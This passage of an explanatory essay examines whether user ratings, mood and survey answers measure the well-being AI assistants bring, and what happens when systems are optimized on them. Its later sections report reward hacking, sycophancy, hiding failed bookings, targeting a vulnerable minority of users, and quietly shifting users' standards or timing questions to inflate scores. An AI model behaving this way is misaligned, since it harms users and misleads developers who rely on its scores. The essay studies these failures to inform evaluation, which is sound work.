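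The researchers measured well-being with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. Well-being didn't differ detectably between the warm and cold versions. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out anything but a small average effect over four weeks. Mood straight after a conversation was 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions, but that difference shrank over the month.

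Users' ratings and their later emotional health ranked the conversation subjects in opposite orders. In the first session, people liked emotional conversations more than political ones, by about 4 points. After a month, those assigned to emotional subjects had worse emotional health than those assigned to politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The effect is small, but a developer who chose between the two subjects by first-session ratings would have picked the one with the worse result.

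A thumbs-up after one conversation is closest to the first-session rating, which favored warmth most strongly. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking chatbot later. Their trial doesn't show whether warmth alone was responsible, because the steering that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. It also compares chatbot users with other chatbot users, so a month of chatting could have affected health even though the groups' health didn't differ.

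### Two weeks without AI

Taking AI away from people who already use it is a more direct test. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84% of them mostly for productivity. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Participants took five surveys between the start and the end of the break, answered short daily questions, and took a final survey two weeks later.

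The effects below are in standard deviations and compare the 14-day group with the one-day group.

| Measure | During the break | Two weeks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Number and frequency of in-person contacts | +0.18 | – |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | – |
| Emotional state | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Broader psychological well-being | No significant effect | No significant effect |
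| Feeling competent | No significant effect at the end | +0.18 |

A developer who tracked users' emotional state or a general well-being score would have concluded that the break from ChatGPT made no difference, while one who tracked loneliness would have concluded that it helped. This illustrates the advantage claimed for flourishing scales, whose separate scores can show a change that a total hides. A drop in loneliness is also plausible, because some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT, and such requests can lead to conversations.

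The loneliness result is suggestive but not secure. A difference as large as the one during the break would arise by chance about 3% of the time if breaks had no effect, and loneliness was one of several main outcomes. Dropout was also uneven, as 86% of the 14-day group completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second less than $6. If contented people were more likely to leave the one-day group, the break would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for dropout, but such adjustments account only for differences the researchers recorded.

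Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the other group. Usage records, which 326 people agreed to share, showed no significant difference. Recorded use varied a lot from person to person, so the records may have missed a real reduction. But people who have just spent two weeks without AI might overstate how much they have changed, and the same bias could affect their answers to a question about loneliness.

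Users' choices are another measure, but a developer can learn little from them here. Everyone in the study had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. That puts an upper limit on what access was worth to them, but it doesn't show whether they would have been better off without it. People who would have refused the money, perhaps because they rely on AI most, weren't in the study.

Even if the effect is real, no assistant could detect it in one user. On a loneliness questionnaire with a high reliability of 0.9, one person's score has to change by about 0.88 standard deviations to be distinguishable from measurement error. The average effect of the break was about a ninth of that.

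### What Claude users say about themselves

The remaining evidence is correlational. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compared Claude users' survey answers with records of their use. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report, says 2,192 people answered in March 2026 and 624 of them answered again in September. The survey covered life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships.

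On the Claude.ai website and app, how much people used Claude had almost no relationship with any of the four scores. The scores did correlate with "intentionality", meaning whether people felt they used AI deliberately and could control how much they used it. The correlation was 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. A developer who used self-knowledge as the proxy would therefore see a much stronger link with intentionality than one who used life satisfaction.

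None of these correlations shows that deliberate use makes people better off. People who are sure of what they think and want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, as Anthropic itself suggests. Some people also rate everything about themselves highly. When the researchers adjusted for this, the links with capability and life satisfaction weakened, though the other two links remained fairly clear.

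The lack of a link between time spent using AI and well-being doesn't prove that use is harmless. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the break on loneliness was no larger for people who used AI for more hours a day, but it was larger for those who had been using ChatGPT for longer. If AI replaces a few conversations a week for nearly everyone who uses it, comparing heavy users with light users could miss the loss.

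Capability was the only one of the four averages that changed significantly over the six months. It fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by three times as much among people aged 18 to 24. The largest fall was in people's agreement that they were continually gaining knowledge and skills. Yet in interviews with 535 users about their abilities, 80% said they had improved a skill or learned a new one, and 15% said a skill had got worse.

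Both can be true, since people may still be learning but more slowly than before, which is how Anthropic interprets the fall. They may also have raised their standards after seeing what AI can do. The timing may also be responsible, since many young people start school or a new job in September. Anthropic found no sign that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no comparison group of non-users.

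Capability ratings would also be a poor way to check whether an assistant is eroding a user's skills. Users who said they had handed a skill over to AI, or that a skill had declined, didn't rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. They may have counted what they can do with Claude's help. The study didn't test skills. Of the new skills people described, 69% involved relying on AI, and a rating can't show how much of those skills would remain without it.

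Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports two further weaknesses. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, and only 28% of the original group answered the second survey. The public health researcher Jon-Patrick Allem said validated measures would have been fairly easy to use. Anthropic was also studying its own product, although the fall in capability is an unfavorable result for the company.

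### Ratings of books

Ratings are only loosely connected to well-being for books as well as chatbots. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Marker, Lehman and Schwartz, 2026) studied book reviews, where readers give a rating and often explain at length what a book did for them. Ratings and the positivity of the reviews correlated only loosely with most kinds of well-being that reviewers expressed. Both were closer to immediate enjoyment than to lasting forms of well-being such as meaning.

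This evidence is indirect, because a review that mentions meaning shows what the reader chose to write, which may differ from how their life went afterwards, and because a book doesn't adapt to its reader as a chatbot does. But it agrees with the month-long trial, in which ratings and mood were better with the warm chatbot and the health questionnaires showed no difference.

### Verdicts by proxy and delay

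Disagreements between measures within a single trial are the most informative, because the people and conversations were the same. Disagreements between trials may come from differences in what the researchers compared or which model they used. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 both date from 2024, and people may respond differently to current chatbots. Early measures weren't always more favorable, since personal advice looked worst right after the conversation.

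None of these studies reported whether people regretted acting on a chatbot's advice, although Liang and colleagues found that regret differed between two shopping chatbots that participants had at first rated almost equally. In the table, "warm" and "cold" refer to the chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

| Proxy | Delay | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiments** | | | |
| Momentary affect | Right after one conversation | Chatbot or journal | Chatbot better |
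| Momentary affect | Right after each conversation, for four weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | Warm slightly better, by a shrinking margin |
| Rating of how engaging the chatbot is | First session, then twentieth | Warm or cold chatbot | Warm better by 11 points, then by 4 |
| Emotional and social health | Four weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No detectable difference |
| Combined well-being score (Luettgau and colleagues) | At once, then 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or hobbies | Advice slightly worse, then no difference |
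| Reported benefit (Luettgau and colleagues) | 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or hobbies | No detectable difference |
| Loneliness (Zhao and colleagues) | During the break, then two weeks after it | 14 days or one day without AI | Longer break slightly better both times |
| Emotional state and broader well-being (Zhao and colleagues) | During the break, then two weeks after it | 14 days or one day without AI | No significant difference |
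| **Correlations and changes without a control group** | | | |
| Reported benefit (Luettgau and colleagues) | 2–3 weeks | People who did or didn't follow the advice | Followers about 1 point higher, for advice and hobbies alike |
| Life satisfaction (Anthropic) | Six months | The same Claude users, before and after | No significant change |
| Capability (Anthropic) | Six months | The same Claude users, before and after | Down 0.09 points out of 5 |

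## How optimizing an answer separates it from well-being

In the chatbot trials, researchers recorded people's answers but didn't adjust the chatbots to improve those answers. Once a developer makes such adjustments, the proxy becomes a target and Goodhart's law applies. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that patterns in data tend to break down once policymakers rely on them to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table are invented.

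| Kind | Why the link breaks | Well-being example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | A user tries ten evening routines and keeps the one with the best mood ratings, which came partly from a good week |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases unlike those in which the link held | Pleasant evenings are usually evenings with friends, but the most pleasant evening an assistant can arrange may be one alone with the assistant |
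| Causal | An intervention changes the score without changing well-being | Users who are doing well write cheerful messages, so an assistant coaxes a user into writing cheerfully |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A company that wants high scores surveys only the users who have just renewed their subscriptions |

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the adversarial kind is too broad to be useful and that the regressional kind isn't what Goodhart had in mind. Goodhart may not have meant regressional effects, but they still matter to a developer because they occur with any imperfect measure, even when everyone is honest. They are also the only kind that a developer can reliably reduce by collecting more answers.

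### The best of 100 options

Suppose an assistant can give a user 100 pieces of advice and knows what score each would get. Each score is the advice's true benefit plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances add to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normally distributed values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring advice gets about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5, on average.

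Benefit and error have the same distribution here, so on average each contributes half of the winning score. The user gets about 1.8 points of benefit, and the other 1.8 points are error. Choosing with a perfect measure would have yielded advice worth 2.5 points, while advice chosen at random would average 0.

With other variances, the share of the winning score that reflects real benefit is the variance of benefit divided by the total variance, which is the formula for reliability. If reliability were 0.25, as in the earlier example of one user's satisfaction over a year, that share would be a quarter.

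Benefit and error may also be related. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for the normal case in which the real share of a very high score is

(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*),

where *a* is the variance of benefit, *b* is the variance of error and *c* is their covariance. Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, so that errors are large and tend to favor bad advice. The share is then −0.25. The best of 100 options would still score about 3.5, but following it would leave the user 0.9 points worse off than average advice would. A developer who had some independent evidence of benefit could notice this beforehand, because scores and benefits would be negatively correlated even among ordinary options.

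When score and true quality aren't normally distributed, choosing the highest score can select a bad output even if the two are strongly correlated. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system with three possible outputs. Two are common. One has a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third appears only 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4, but a superficial feature raises its score to 0.64. Because the third output is so rare, the correlation between score and quality is still 0.88, but a system that always chose the highest score would choose the worst output.

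### When a very high score is mostly error

Unlike other distributions, the normal distribution makes very large errors so rare that a very high score is still good evidence of benefit. The table shows how many times more likely a score is if the benefit is 2 than if it is 0.

| Type of error | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 3,000 | 66 million | 10⁸⁶ |
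| Laplace, scale 1 (each further point is rarer by the same factor) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Heavy-tailed, with frequency falling as 1/error⁴ | 7.7 | 2.4 | 1.08 |

Suppose a score is the benefit of a piece of advice plus some error. Advice with no benefit needs an error of 100 to score 100, and advice with a benefit of 2 needs an error of 98. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 98 is barely more common than one of 100, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of benefit. The highest-scoring advice is then, on average, about as good as advice chosen at random.

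In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result. If error is independent of benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average benefit of options scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all options as the threshold rises. If the independent error is sufficiently light-tailed and benefit has no upper limit, that average grows without limit. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyzed benefits that have an upper limit. As the number of options grows, the benefit of the highest-scoring option approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off below it with Laplace errors, and falls back to the average with heavy-tailed errors.

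Limiting answers to a scale from 0 to 10 caps the score but doesn't solve the problem. As Gui and colleagues point out, choosing the highest score depends only on how the scores rank. If some trick gets a 10 from almost any user and honest help rarely gets more than a 9, optimization will favor the trick.

All these results except those of Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that errors are independent of benefit. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post using the same model, considers this implausible, and Kwa and colleagues also think it fails in practice. Gui and colleagues show that if errors vary most for the least beneficial options, even normally distributed errors can make the top-scoring option worse than a random choice. For example, if empty reassurance delights some users and irritates others while honest advice gets steadier ratings, most of the top scores could go to reassurance.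 El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful.

### Splitting effort between a life and an answer

An assistant can also change its options instead of only choosing among them. It can raise a score by improving the user's life or by improving the answer directly. Suppose it has *E* units of effort and spends *x* of them on the user's life. Then

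answer = *r* × *B*(*x*) + *I*(*E* − *x*),

where *B* is the benefit to the user, *r* is how much the answer rises per point of benefit, and *I* is inflation, the rise in the answer that comes with no benefit. Assume that both kinds of effort have diminishing returns, and write *B*′ and *I*′ for the gain from a little more of each. An assistant that maximizes the answer will put all its effort into inflation when

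*r* × *B*′(0) ≤ *I*′(*E*).

A system optimized to raise a user's answer about their well-being may inflate the answer without helping the user at all. This happens when the first bit of effort spent on real help would raise the answer no more than the last bit spent on inflating it.

Asking the user too early can be enough to eliminate real help. Suppose the assistant has five units of effort. Successive units of real help would add 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 points of benefit, and successive units of inflation would add 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 points to the answer. If the developer asks after a week, when a fifth of the benefit has appeared, *r* is 0.2. The first unit of help then adds 0.2 to the answer, less than the 0.3 from the last unit of inflation, so an assistant optimizing the answer puts all five units into inflation. The answer rises by 2.5 points and the user's life doesn't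 improve. If the developer asks after a year and *r* is 0.8, the assistant puts two units into real help and the user gains 1.8 points.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) develops a broader model based on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on employees who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure. In this model, the assistant gives a weight of λ to the score and 1 − λ to real benefit. In the one-week example, the first unit of help would be worth 0.2λ + (1 − λ) to the assistant and the last unit of inflation would be worth 0.3λ, so all the effort would go to inflation only if λ were above 0.91. A modest concern for the user would prevent complete neglect, though most of the effort could still go to inflating the answer.

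Wang and Huang prove that, whatever the training method, the assistant never puts more effort into unmeasured aspects of quality than would be best, and usually puts in less. They are comparing it with an ideal assistant, so a user could still be far better off than with no assistant. The proof also assumes that effort spent on one aspect does nothing for the others. That is often false for well-being, since an evening with friends can improve both a measured mood and an unmeasured friendship.

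### The cheapest way to raise each proxy

An assistant can raise momentary affect with comfort and distraction. Anderson and colleagues mention someone who enjoys scrolling through social media with snacks while knowing that it isn't good for them. In the evening-course example, the assistant could suggest skipping class, which would raise the user's mood that evening from 4 to 6. Making the class more enjoyable would take much more work. A hedonist would count the pleasant evening as a real benefit, but would also count any later unhappiness it caused, which a prompt that evening can't detect.

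One good evening might be enough to raise the remembered rating. Suppose the best moment of the course was a 9 and the last class would have been a 7. The peak-end rule, which averages the two, predicts a rating of 8. If an assistant helped turn the last class into a party and so raised it to a 9, the predicted rating would rise to 9, with the other 39 evenings unchanged.

An assistant can raise a user's reported life satisfaction by choosing when to ask. Suppose the random error in an answer has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and the assistant can tell from the conversation which of five moments has the most favorable error. The largest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the answer rises by about 1.3 points with no change in the user's life. That is more than six times the average effect of unemployment in the Australian survey. Real assistants would predict the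 error less well and gain less. An assistant could also lower the user's expectations, for instance by remarking that most careers stall by 40, which would produce a response shift without improving the user's career.

A flourishing scale makes some of these tricks harder because it covers several parts of life, but it still omits others. VanderWeele's scale has no domain for autonomy. An assistant trained on it could take over the user's budget, diet and social calendar, and the user might report better finances, health and relationships while losing the habit of making decisions. Training on Ryff's scales would protect autonomy but would not directly reward the assistant for improving the user's savings.

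Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about such omissions. If every feature of the world uses some of a limited supply of resources, fully maximizing a proxy drives each feature it omits to its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were above that value, the optimizer could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase a measured one. The theorem describes the end of the process, so it doesn't show how quickly the omitted features decline. It also doesn't cover improvements that use no resources.

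An assistant can reduce a user's regret about a course by not mentioning a cheaper one. It could also provide justifications, perhaps by asking "What are you proudest of having learned?" just before asking about regret. That question is kind and may do the user good, but it would also make the answer about regret a less reliable guide to whether the course was a good choice.

An assistant can raise its life-satisfaction scores without intending to. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the highest scores. The winning version may score well because it happens to ask about life satisfaction at the end of cheerful conversations, even though nothing in it represents the score or a plan to raise it. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this kind of selection with evolution. They also discuss the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British officials in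 India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Selection by score can produce the same result without anyone knowing, whereas the breeders exploited the reward deliberately.

### A warning about happiness statistics

In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2008), the economists Frey and Stutzer argued that making national happiness an official goal would distort the statistics, because governments would manipulate the index and citizens would misreport their happiness to influence policy.

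Frey and Stutzer cite precedents for the first kind of distortion. Some governments lowered official unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed in the workforce. To join Europe's monetary union, countries had to keep budget deficits within 3% of GDP and public debt within 60%, and several, notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to appear to comply. A government that couldn't manipulate a happiness index could instead replace it with a more flattering one, since there are many to choose from. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) and *Happiness and Public Policy* (Stutzer, 2019) repeat the warning.

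The precedents involve other statistics, so they support the warning only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because an AI company could choose whichever proxy makes its product look best. A company selling the warm chatbot from Kirk and colleagues' trial, for example, would prefer first-session ratings to the health questionnaires.

Misreporting may be a bigger problem for an assistant than for a government. One citizen's answer hardly affects a national average, so citizens gain little by lying. But when an assistant adapts to one user, that user's answer is the entire score. A user who notices that low ratings bring gentler replies has a reason to give them, and one who is tired of the questions may answer 10 to make them stop.

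### When optimizing a score still helps

Imperfect scores can still be useful to a developer. In the example with normal errors, choosing by score gave the user 1.8 points of benefit, while ignoring the score would have given them none. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that choosing the best of only four answers by proxy score produced results that people liked significantly more.

The amount of selection matters. Suppose one option in 1,000 is a trick that outscores every honest option but is worth 0 on average.

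| Options compared | Chance that a trick wins | Average benefit without tricks | Average benefit with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The tricks hardly matter with four options but remove the whole gain with 10,000, even though the score itself is no worse than before. A developer who tested only four or even 100 options would probably conclude that the score was safe to optimize.

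Weak optimization helps if high scores still go with high benefits among the options that selection reaches. When scores and benefits are jointly normal, any positive correlation guarantees this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimization also tends to stay useful when benefits have a heavier tail than errors in the score. This could be true of advice if a few suggestions greatly improve people's lives and no trick raises the score by as much.

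Gui and colleagues checked real scores for 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as good as average. The six exceptions all involved writing code. In one of them, correctness was highest when the system chose the higher-scoring of two answers, and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose the highest-scoring of 32. This is encouraging about modest selection, but it doesn't show what happens with more than 32 answers. It also provides little evidence about advice on how to live, which can't be checked against an answer key.

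Developers also need to know when to stop optimizing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for several common ways of choosing among answers, the true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. Finding that peak requires some data on the true reward, but for well-being a developer has only other proxies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a safe stopping point for developers who know the most the proxy might differ from the true goal. Because this stopping point is cautious, training may end while more of it would still have helped.

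Whether maximizing a score helps a user also depends on what the score leaves out and where the user starts. In one of Neth's examples, a world has two features, happiness and beauty, and its value is their sum. Maximizing happiness alone within a fixed budget leaves happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. The total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if both started at 2, but falls from 6 to 4.25 if both started at 3. A user whose life is already fairly balanced therefore has more to lose from an assistant that maximizes a single measure.

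Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse overall, which requires knowing only the direction of change. That direction can still be hard to see in one person's life. For example, error alone could explain the fall in the evening-course user's relationships score.

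## What happens when AI systems are trained on users' approval

Researchers have tested some of these predictions by training chatbots to win users' approval. In 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' ratings.

### Simulated thumbs-up ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by language models. The conversations dealt with personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. At first, the trained models almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of training, they learned to encourage harmful plans, hide failed bookings and agree with extreme opinions, because the simulated users rewarded this.

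In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from clues in the conversation, and it treated nearly everyone else properly.

A developer who watched only average scores would probably miss this. Suppose the harmful replies lower life satisfaction by 2 points for 2% of users, which lowers the average by 0.04 points. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 across users, a comparison of the old and new models with 10,000 users each can only distinguish differences above about 0.06 points from chance. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change either. The models' written reasoning didn't help reveal the harm, since it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user.

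These results show that training can find such users if they exist, but not how many real people resemble them. Later work used real people. Liang and colleagues' shoppers, for example, regretted more purchases after using the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a less harmful failure in a chatbot trained partly to earn "love" reactions. People often leave that reaction when they end a conversation, and the version trained hardest on it began answering gibberish with "Bye!" This is a causal Goodhart effect, because a goodbye tends to accompany satisfaction but doesn't cause it.

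### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, the model flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

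The ratings may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI described its diagnosis as preliminary and reported no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the effect they caused.

The account gives more detail about why nobody stopped the release. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, measuring their ratings, which version they preferred and how much they used it, and the users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it released the update based on the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check because it relied largely on the same kind of approval the training had rewarded. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy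 in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### When a chatbot takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer flattery even when it affects their judgment. It first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the user in 51% of disputes where a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

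They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, on scales that go up to 7.

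| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
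| Intention to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. Neither making the reply warmer nor telling participants that it came from a human instead of an AI significantly changed their judgments of the conflict.

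The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report telling the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants with real conflicts were presumably in the right, so being less willing to apologize may have done them no harm. People who prefer approval to condemnation might like a tactful, candid adviser just as much as an approving one. The experiments measured intentions, so they don't show who actually apologized or came back to the chatbot.

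Even so, the imagined disputes show that approval can raise ratings while making people surer of a view that most others reject. Accurate answers may not get higher ratings either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Those whose chatbot argued for the theory found the chatbot more informative, and trusted AI more, than those whose chatbot argued against it.

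### Training on a simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user's momentary affect as the training target. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played a person with a problem and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The score at the end of the conversation was the reward. The Tencent researchers instructed the model they were training to improve its "friend's" mood or make the relationship closer. The model's average score on their main test rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the best commercial model they compared it with.

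The main test used the same simulator as the training, so it could show whether the model had learned to please that simulator. Other tests showed that the model's mathematical ability had barely declined. Wang and colleagues also tested the model with a more demanding simulated user, and it scored 59.6. They gave no score for the untrained model with that user, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement carried over.

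None of these tests could show whether a real person would feel better, or still feel better the next morning. Wang and colleagues argue that their score resists gaming because the simulator derives it through consistent, explicit reasoning, but the simulator could still make the same error every time.

As training went on, the model praised users and expressed empathy much more often, but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but it could equally be a move toward flattery. Testing the model on users who were clearly in the wrong, as Cheng and colleagues did with other models, would help distinguish the two. One reason to worry is that *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth also made models more sycophantic, even though the instructions for making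 replies warmer were to leave the facts unchanged.

### How easily a chatbot can change a user's standards

An assistant trained on approval could also raise its ratings by changing what users expect or value. The closest large field test concerned a political opinion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants spent eight weeks with a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

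The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. These shifts amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a specific monthly payment, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of it may have faded later.

If an assistant could shift answers about life satisfaction by the same fractions of a standard deviation, the shifts would be about 0.07 and 0.7 points on the 0-to-10 question used earlier. Neither would stand out in one user's record, but even the smaller shift would probably show up in a comparison of two versions of the assistant with 10,000 users each, so a developer could still select for it.

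A personal assistant would plausibly have more influence than the covert chatbot, which brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations and never reached 40% of its users. People who ask an assistant for advice about their lives constantly give it openings to discuss what a good life is. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later.

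However, people whose earlier conversations offered more chances to mention basic income heard more of the arguments but weren't more persuaded. With covert persuasion, users also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A reward model scored the covert replies higher than openly persuasive ones. Training on approval might therefore favor subtle influence over open argument, though subtle influence was much weaker in this study.

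### What each remedy blocks and misses

Delayed follow-ups stop an assistant from earning credit for false promises and short-lived comfort. But they miss harm that users never recognize, as with the Claude users who still believed conspiracy theories after acting on them. They also miss people who don't reply. Suppose an assistant helps 80% of users and harms 20%. If half of the users it helped reply, but only a fifth of those it harmed do, 91% of the replies will come from users it helped.

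In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) address a similar shortage of survey answers on a large recommendation platform. They trained a model to predict the missing answers and rewarded the recommender for predicted satisfaction. They report promising results from live experiments, but the predictions introduce new errors that a recommender could learn to exploit.

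A developer can use a measure kept out of training to detect when a target has risen without any benefit to users. Neither OpenAI's user trial nor RLVER's main test was independent of training in this way. The developer has to use such a measure sparingly, because repeated testing gives harmful versions more chances to pass by luck. If each harmful version has a 5% chance of passing and the developer keeps revising until one does, the chance of a false pass within 20 attempts is 64%. The developer also can't use the measure to detect errors it shares with the target. For example, both could rise if users lowered their expectations.

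If an independent party asks the questions, the assistant can't choose the wording or benefit from the user's politeness, and the company can't quietly drop an unflattering measure. Independent questioning doesn't undo any effect the assistant has already had on the user's standards, and it requires trusting another organization with private answers. The independent party also needs some power over releases, since OpenAI released the update despite its own testers' doubts.

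In the earlier example, asking only when the user was cheerful added 1.3 points. Random timing prevents this, but the assistant mustn't know the schedule, or it could cheer the user up just before asking. Random timing doesn't remove an influence that is present all the time.

Setting minimum levels for several proxies stops an assistant from improving one by greatly worsening another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests this approach for the chatbot that kept saying goodbye. Suppose a needless goodbye raises the "love" score by 3 points and lowers the helpfulness score by 2. If the developer adds the scores, training favors the goodbye, but a minimum for helpfulness could rule it out. Minimums should cover the worst-treated users as well as the average, or the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment would still go unnoticed.

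A minimum standard works only as well as the measure used to enforce it. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began discouraging users from booking at all. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to 75% of the training data, although it improved the models' scores on safety tests.

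Stopping optimization early protects better against rare, bizarre replies than against flattery, which isn't rare. If half of a model's replies take the user's side, a set of four independent replies will include at least one that does so 94% of the time. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behavior after only a few rounds of training.

Pausing when proxies disagree would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the testers' impressions conflicted with the users' ratings. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such warnings even when user trials look good. Proxies that are all wrong in the same direction won't trigger a pause, and after a pause someone still has to decide which proxy to believe. One user's scores will often disagree by chance, so pausing makes more sense before a release to millions of people than before each piece of advice.

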